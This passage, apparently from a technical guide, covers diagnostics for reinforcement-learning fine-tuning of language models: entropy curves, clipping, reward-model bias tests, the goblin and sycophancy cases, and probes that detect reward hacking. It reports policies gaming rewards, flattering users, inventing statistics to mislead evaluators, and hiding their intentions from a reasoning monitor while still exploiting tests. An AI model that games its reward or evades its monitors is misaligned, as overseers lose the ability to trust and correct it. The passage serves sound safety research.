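*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) averages this quantity over the tokens of each response and then over the batch. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes a PPO variant, instead averages $-\log \pi_\theta$ of the sampled tokens. Both have the same expected value at each position, but the second is noisier. For the confident distribution above, it gives 0.03 for 97% of samples and 4.6 for the rest.

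The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies, so 500 tokens at 0.2 nats each add up to 100 nats. A policy can raise this total just by writing longer responses.

Answer entropy is calculated from the distribution of final answers, regardless of how the responses are worded. If 12 of 16 responses give one answer and 4 give another, the answer entropy is 0.56 nats. It can differ sharply from token entropy. If a policy always gives the same answer but phrases it in many ways, its token entropy is high and its answer entropy is zero. Conversely, suppose one token in a 500-token response decides between two equally likely answers, and the other 499 tokens each have probability 1. The average token entropy is then only 0.0014 nats, but the answer entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers.

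### Collapse and explosion

Entropy collapse is a fall in the policy's entropy towards zero, after which the policy hardly explores. In GRPO, near-identical responses then get near-identical scores, which leaves little or no learning signal. The average reward can stay level for a long time because the policy keeps repeating responses that already score well, so the reward curve does not show that the policy has lost the chance to find better ones.

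Entropy explosion is a sudden rise in entropy in which probability spreads to unsuitable tokens and the text becomes incoherent. The reward may not fall until such tokens are common, because one odd token often leaves the final answer intact. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 0.01% at each position, about 5% of 500-token responses contain at least one. At 0.1% the share is 39%, and at 1% it is 99%. The entropy curve can also change little at first, since spreading 1% of the probability evenly over 1,000 unsuitable tokens adds only about 0.12 nats.

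### The covariance account

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives how entropy changes when training changes the policy slightly:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\Big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big)$$

Entropy falls when training favours tokens that were already likely and rises when it favours unlikely ones. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the advantage. In the simplest version, each token's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage, and an update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

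$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\, A(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and only the likely one leads to a reward of 1. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is 0.20 and entropy falls. If only the unlikely token earns the reward, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises. Training therefore lowers entropy where the policy's preference was right and raises it where the preference was wrong. *CE-GPPO* sorts tokens in the same way:

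| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training and matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) made the same comparison and found only weak rank correlations. The paper suggests that the derivation fails in practice because it assumes plain gradient descent, which real runs do not use. The derivation may explain the curve's general direction better than its step-to-step changes.

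Cui and colleagues also fitted a relation between entropy and the validation score $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. A June 2025 blog post on *The Entropy Mechanism* describes training 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

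The prediction is impressive, but the exponential form matters little because $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$ at low entropy, which makes the formula nearly a straight line. It mainly describes a score that rises as entropy falls. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula of the same shape, but for the entropy of whole responses. The derivation assumes that the fully trained policy earns the maximum reward and that the learning rate follows a particular decaying schedule.

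At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy gains performance by losing entropy, and stops improving when it has none left. But the ceiling can move under two remedies they propose. Clip-Cov removes the gradient of a small share of the tokens with the highest covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page by the same team in the documentation of the verl training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which it flattened out under ordinary GRPO. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6% and 38.6%, respectively. The fitted relation therefore describes runs without interventions to preserve entropy, and does not limit what other methods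 can reach.

### How clipping moves entropy

Clipping changes entropy by removing some tokens from the update. *CE-GPPO* found that the tokens outside the clipping band are mostly unlikely ones. Compared with an unclipped update, upper clipping lowers entropy because it stops unlikely tokens with a positive advantage from gaining more probability. Lower clipping raises entropy because it stops unlikely tokens with a negative advantage from losing more probability.

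Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping on entropy by training on coin-toss rewards. Such rewards favour no token, so without clipping the expected change in entropy is zero to a first approximation. With the usual clipping band of 0.2 on each side, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so upper clipping had the stronger effect. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping also explains the benchmark gains that some models make under random rewards, as Mao and colleagues describe.

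The effect depends on how confident pretrained models are. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. Park and colleagues also tried a model with random initial weights, whose predictions are close to uniform. Its entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats over the run, even with a much narrower clipping band.

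Their proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every token at every position, so they also tested a real model with the AdamW optimiser. After one shared update, they copied the complete training state and ran the next update from each copy with different clipping settings. Upper clipping alone lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and lower clipping alone raised it by 0.0005 nats.

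When correct answers were rewarded, entropy fell even with upper clipping switched off, although the same setting had raised entropy when rewards were random. Clipping therefore explains only part of an ordinary decline in entropy, and none of it in a run with one update per batch, where nothing is ever clipped.

A common remedy for entropy collapse is to raise the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), which adjusts the limits during training, also found that entropy tended to rise when the upper limit was larger. *POPE* (2026) warns that raising the limit can make entropy explode on hard problems. Successful responses to these problems are rare and contain unlikely tokens, often words such as "Wait" that can be continued in many ways. A higher limit lets these tokens gain some probability, but a few gradient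 steps are not enough to concentrate the policy's probability on the successful response. Over many batches, these partial changes spread the probability more and more widely.

### A collapse and a failed repair

Verma documents five attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using automatically computed rewards. Two of the attempts added an entropy bonus, the policy's entropy times a fixed coefficient, to the training objective.

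| Attempt | Entropy control | What entropy did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded, and the output became noise |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Did not stabilise |
| 4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

In the first attempt, responses to the same prompt became alike and learning stalled, but nothing crashed and the reward could still look acceptable. The bonus in the second attempt overcorrected, because the policy could earn it just by being uncertain. The guide is inconsistent about the third attempt. One table says the downward pressure returned, while another lists a slower explosion.

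Verma argues that no constant coefficient can work because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. Two failed settings are not enough to show this, but other evidence also suggests it. For *Magistral* (2025), Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient on two datasets. Entropy fell on mathematics alone and exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code. A higher upper clipping limit worked better on both. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) also notes that small coefficients fail to prevent collapse while large ones can cause an explosion, and it proposes a coefficient that adapts during training.

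The fifth attempt had the best-looking entropy curve, but the model's quality is less certain. Its best checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, whereas two later evaluations of this version on 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. Its final entropy was more than three times the first attempt's starting entropy, so a healthy value from one run is a poor threshold for another.

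### High entropy and over-optimisation

If falling entropy can stall a run, it is tempting to reward high entropy throughout. Maximum-entropy RLHF does this in place of the KL penalty. The version that Çağatan and Akgün tested uses

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the response length $|y|$ keeps the policy from increasing its entropy bonus by generating longer responses. In the summarisation experiments, the bonus fell in stable runs and rose in over-optimised ones.

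With the 1-billion-parameter model and a low learning rate, training was stable and improved on the starting model, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, every setting led to over-optimisation and none beat the starting model. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten to twenty times as high.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus may differ in effect because they respond differently when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows whenever a response becomes less likely, however strange the response is. Narrowing PPO's clipping band to 0.0001 did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

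Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus, rewarding low entropy, to test whether the bonus was causing over-optimisation. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at a learning rate where the ordinary bonus had failed to do so, but no coefficient worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The link between rising entropy and over-optimisation in these single-seed runs is a correlation, but the runs are still good evidence that high entropy does not protect against reward hacking, since a policy can exploit the same flaw in many wordings.

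### What a fall in entropy means

Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. If a policy starts with equal probability on two answers and training raises one of them to 95%, the answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise notes that, within a single chain of reasoning, low entropy can reflect justified confidence or premature commitment, and high entropy can reflect useful exploration or confusion.

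*ERR+* (2026) found that entropy drops more sharply in correct chains of reasoning than in incorrect ones. This drop occurs across positions within a response, however, so it is weak evidence about a decline in entropy over training steps.

In their experiments on shortening mathematical reasoning, Zhang and colleagues rewarded low entropy directly, using minus the summed token entropy as the reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1% to 34% as it finished more answers within the length limit, but the model then collapsed. Their reward for short responses also improved the model before it collapsed. The two rewards overlap because each extra token can only add to the summed entropy.

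Average token entropy does not show which tokens are losing entropy. Suppose a 500-token response has 50 tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each and 450 with 0.01 nats each. The average is 0.11 nats, and nearly all of it comes from the 50 high-entropy tokens, where the policy still has several plausible choices. Plotting the 90th or 95th percentile of token entropy next to the average shows whether entropy is falling at those tokens.

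Two companion measures help to separate learning from collapse. One is the number of distinct final answers among, say, 16 responses to each prompt in a fixed set. The other is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two policies with the same average accuracy of 50% can have very different pass@32. If a policy solves every problem half of the time, its pass@32 is almost 100%. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@32 is 50%, and repeated attempts give it no new successes to learn from.

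Park and colleagues measured both average accuracy and pass@32 for a 7-billion-parameter model on four mathematics benchmarks, with three runs per setting:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower clipping | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper clipping | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing upper clipping, which keeps entropy higher, left average accuracy almost unchanged but raised pass@32 by 5 points. The standard deviation between runs was nearly 3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate set of 15 clipping settings with a smaller model, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy. A developer who checks only average accuracy could therefore miss a drop in pass@32 when entropy collapses.

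Read together, the curves suggest different explanations:

| Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@k | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Steady or rising | Learning |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | More reliable on familiar problems, fewer problems within reach |
| Falls | Flat | Falls | Collapse |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Explosion |

Pass@k is misleading when correct answers are easy to guess. On four-option questions, random guessing succeeds at least once in 32 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Pass@k also requires a definition of success, which open-ended prompts lack. For those prompts, a trusted judge can score the best of $k$ responses. Someone also has to decide which responses differ in substance, because a program that compares text counts two wordings of the same answer as distinct.

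## Checks on the outputs themselves

If the reward itself is wrong, the reward, KL, clipping and entropy curves can all look as they would in a good run, so someone also has to examine the policy's responses.

### Why the curves cannot reveal a wrong reward

The argument has three premises:

1. The reward curve averages the reward model's scores.
2. The KL, clipping and entropy curves use only the probabilities that the policy, its earlier snapshots and the reference policy give to tokens.
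3. The true quality of a response enters neither calculation.

Two runs can therefore have identical curves and differ in quality. Suppose two groups of people agree on every comparison in the reward model's training data but disagree about a kind of response the data doesn't contain, such as fluent answers with invented sources. Their comparisons produce the same reward model and, with the same random seed, the same run and curves. If the policy ends up inventing sources, it has improved for one group and become worse for the other. The log doesn't show which group the developer's users belong to.

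*Evaluation Blindness* calls a failure structural if no calculation on the available signals could detect it, and incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has set it up. A wrong reward is a structural failure for anyone who has only the training log, but an incidental one for a developer who can sample responses and have them judged.

Several curves shifting together has marked failure in practice, as in the collapse that Zheng and colleagues documented. Some common failures, such as repeating one template, change the policy's probabilities in a recognisable way, so an unusual combination of curves is a good reason to read some responses. But the same curves also move in successful runs, and other failures barely affect them, so quality can fall without a clear change in the curves.

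Suppose the reference policy uses a pet phrase in 0.1% of its responses, and training raises this to 2% and changes nothing else. The divergence for a whole response is

$$0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.001} + 0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.999} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats}$$

At $\beta = 0.05$ this reduces the policy's reward by 0.002 points. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about flattery. KL divergence adds up changes in probability regardless of what they mean, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with only a small penalty. Ordinary curves can give reason to suspect a problem, but normal-looking curves are no evidence that the reward is right.

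### Comparing responses with and without a feature

A feature comparison tests whether the reward favours a particular trait, such as flattery, bold type or a stock phrase. Length is one such feature. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the feature and one without it, and scores both. The average difference is

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

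where $A$ is the feature. The plot has one row for each set of prompts, with the average difference on the horizontal axis, an error bar and a vertical line at zero. A companion plot shows the share of the policy's responses that contain the feature at each checkpoint. If the reward favours the feature and its frequency climbs, the reward is a likely cause.

The rows need to stay separate because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Across 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A preference for lists is reasonable in how-to guides, so a positive difference can't be called a fault without checking whether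 people share the preference.

Natural pairs can mislead because responses with a feature usually differ in other ways too. Most researchers therefore ask a language model to add or remove the feature, but rewriting also makes other changes, such as smoother grammar. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by having the model remove the feature and then put it back. They compare the two rewrites, which both carry the model's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also rewrites twice, and it collects human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. It can then report how often the preference model chooses the version with more of the feature and how often that choice differs from the human majority.

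Someone still has to think of the feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried to automate this step. Their program shows a language model several responses with their scores and asks what the high-scoring ones have in common. It tests each suggestion on rewritten pairs, keeps those that the reward model likes and a judge model dislikes, and asks for variations. One line of suggestions, on prompts about political opinions, went as follows:

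| Feature | Average reward difference | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The search began with a typo in one sampled response, a triple space, which few people would have thought to test for. On prompts about made-up events, the program found a preference for invented quotations from officials, so the team tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means about 93% of people should prefer the invented version, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

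Ten of the 17 candidate features that reached the final test held up for both the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the judge was a language model, these are disagreements between two models, although the examples are plainly undesirable. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of responses to find six suspicious preferences in another reward model, including preferences for polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

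Both methods can run before policy training starts, but they find only features that appear in the sampled responses. The survey describes a related test that can be used during training. It edits the current policy's outputs and checks whether the score changes more when the formatting is altered than when the content is damaged.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, a habit that no training metric had flagged. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the creature words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

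The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. If the words made no difference to the reward, the expected share would be about half. With 21 datasets, the smallest number that gives 76.2%, chance alone would produce a share at least this high only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because datasets can resemble each other and the company picked out this reward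 because it stood out from the others.

The comparison used natural pairs, so it does not show whether the word itself raised the score. Responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the response again would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI also reports only how often the score difference was positive, not how large it was.

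OpenAI tracked creature mentions over training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it, which the reward comparison could not have shown. All prompts share the same weights, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under others. The habit can also spread when developers reuse the policy's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A frequency plot should therefore include prompts on which the suspect reward was never used.

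OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect, because the account includes no run in which only the reward was removed.

People noticed the words before anyone measured them. A partial substitute for that noticing is to compare every word's frequency in the current policy's responses with its frequency in the reference policy's, then read responses containing the words that have risen most. This can find words nobody suspected, but it misses traits that have no fixed vocabulary, such as flattery.

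### When people approve of worse answers

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed checks that involved its outputs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

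The expert testers' list of things to look for did not include sycophancy, and no release evaluation measured it. Some testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI trusted the good results from offline evaluations and A/B tests and released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, and later said it would let qualitative concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good.

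The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the response. A policy trained to win users' approval will probably do well on such a test even if it has become worse in other ways.

Other studies have found that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions, measuring accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or different answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to put accuracy first, 59.6% for the version without special instructions, and 8.7% for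 the version told to agree with the user.

About 400 people then used these versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on an email. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the least accurate one about the same as the version without special instructions. However, neither task had a single right answer, so participants had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. The study also varied instructions rather than training.

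Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested training directly. They trained one policy to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct:

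| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators had three minutes per question, which was far too little time to read a passage in full. The trained policy made its wrong answers more convincing with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

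Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and raised serious objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the policy could not learn to answer them correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

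They repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

The original numbers are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They still illustrate what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts and the evaluators are in a hurry. Preference data can be collected under similar conditions. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links.

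A human evaluation is more informative if it includes questions with known answers. One plot can then show approval, correctness and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people accept) at each checkpoint. Suppose half of the answers are correct throughout, and people accept 90% of the correct ones. If they accept 30% of the wrong answers at first and 50% later, approval rises from 60% to 70% even though the policy is no more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the mix of questions would not affect it. More time and access to sources would also help the evaluators.

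### Hacking rate over training

When developers know what an exploit looks like, they can plot a hacking-rate curve, which shows the share of responses that exploit the reward at each training step. The curve requires a detector, such as a program that looks for code written to fool the tests, and is only as accurate as that detector.

The start of hacking, called its onset, depends on the definition. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts a model as hacking when exploits outnumber correct responses, or when its rate of correct responses has fallen below half of the base model's. A policy with 30% exploits, 20% correct responses and 50% ordinary failures is hacking by the second definition but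 not by the first.

Both definitions come from work with automatic checkers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards based on written grading criteria. It compares the proxy reward with a clean reward without the known flaw, and defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the two rewards and the amount of shortcut behaviour both pass their thresholds. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common result, to avoid depending on one choice. Exploits based on tone or word choice tended to appear early, and self-praise appeared later.

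In October 2026, Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset before a run starts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. One version let the policy supply its own test function, and the other let it hard-code the answers to the visible examples. The full dataset has 325 runs. A starting policy that hacked more often did not always reach the onset sooner, so they built a simulator of the whole training process.

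The simulator, SimHack, stores three probabilities for each prompt: that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form,

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities, $B_t$ is the batch of simulated responses and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and $\beta$ adds new behaviour, including hacks that spread from one prompt to another. Deng and colleagues fit both to a few real runs.

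They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted eight new training recipes for the larger one, with 100 simulated runs each:

| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

For a recipe whose median onset is step 200, an error of 11.3% is about 23 steps. Predicting the other runs from five real runs was less accurate because the onset varies a lot between seeds.

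The team also used SimHack to choose the order of the training prompts. In real runs, the four orders chosen this way delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Hacking tended to start earlier when training began with easy problems or used more responses per prompt. The effect of more responses is plausible for rare exploits, because a larger group is more likely to contain one. If 1% of responses to a prompt are hacks, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

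These predictions apply to known loopholes with working detectors, and they require earlier runs on the same pool of prompts. RLHF developers seldom have either, because a learned reward model's flaws are usually unknown until policy training exposes them.

### Diagnostics from hidden states

Some researchers look for signs of hacking in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the policy's final layer shrinks these numbers:

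$$\Delta E = \lVert h^{\text{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}} \rVert_1$$

Here $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are the hidden states that enter and leave the layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. The plot shows this energy loss at each training step, averaged over all response tokens. It rose during PPO in each model they tested, on dialogue and summarisation. The rise was larger for responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked than for normal ones.

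Energy loss also rises in normal responses, so no particular level marks the start of hacking. The histogram that separates hacked from normal responses needs a judge to label them. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss reduces the upper limit on how closely a response can depend on its prompt, but this limit can fall without the dependence itself falling.

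*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks inside the reward model instead. It trains the reward model to compress each response into a small set of numbers $z$, then measures how far a response lies from those of the fine-tuned starting model:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ describe the starting model's responses, so $D$ is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlated features. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were clear outliers. Unusually good responses could presumably be outliers too, and subtle exploits might not stand out.

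A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one on a model fine-tuned to hack and a normal version of the same model, then uses it to estimate whether a response is a hack while the model is still writing it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) probe for an earlier sign, the policy's ability to tell when the proxy will accept a wrong answer. Their probe score predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while few responses were hacks. If this holds in other settings, a probe could reveal the risk of hacking before a hacking-rate curve shows an increase.

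A probe that works on one kind of failure may not work on another. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had scored 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a deliberately backdoored model, where guessing would score 50%. On their own RLHF-trained policies, it did little better than chance. The truncated training prompts may be part of the reason, since a policy that lacks the facts may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

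Hidden states contain information about human preferences. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared pairs of responses and found that the policy's deeper layers represented them less similarly when people had liked one and not the other. They also fed these states into the reward model during training, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%. But because the reward then depends on the hidden states, the policy may learn to change them.

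### When a diagnostic becomes a target

Once training penalises a warning sign, the policy can reduce it either by behaving better or by hiding bad behaviour from the detector. Wang, Tian and colleagues apply this concern to every measure used in training, including those that only determine when to stop. They cite a study of coding tasks in which a monitor read the policy's written reasoning. After the monitor's output became part of the reward, policies learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to exploit the tests.

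Diagnostics based on hidden states are subject to the same pressure. Miao and colleagues turned energy loss into a penalty and report better responses with it. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 judged the resulting Llama model better than one trained with PPO and a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons and worse in 11%. The penalty may be useful, but energy loss is no longer an independent check on that run, because training has held it down whether or not hacking has stopped. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) likewise builds hidden-state scores for shortcuts into GRPO's advantages.

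How the penalty enters training seems to matter. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), subtracting the probe's score from the reward kept hacking low with all three random seeds, while adding the score directly to the loss failed with one seed for one version of the probe. A penalty in the loss may make the probe easier to evade because it lets the optimiser change the hidden states themselves, whereas a penalty on the reward only makes the flagged responses less likely.

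After training with the penalty on the reward, the probes still flagged nearly all of a set of hacked responses, with few false alarms. This is evidence against the view that any measure used in training soon becomes worthless. But the experiment supplied those responses to the model, so it shows only that the probes still detect familiar hacks, and they might miss a new one found by the trained policy.

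*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a plot that tracks how well a probe detects hacking during a run. At every tenth update, the plot compares the accuracy of the original probe and a newly fitted one on the same held-out responses. If only the original probe loses accuracy, the policy still represents hacking but in a different form. If both lose accuracy, a simple probe can no longer find the information. The paper also tries a probe that reads the responses through a frozen copy of the starting model. Training cannot change this copy, so the policy can evade the probe only by writing different text.

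The simplest precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training, ideally one built from different examples. Using it to choose a checkpoint still selects to some extent for models that evade it, though much less than training does. This effect builds up if a developer uses the same detector to choose among dozens of runs, so it helps to replace the held-out examples from time to time.
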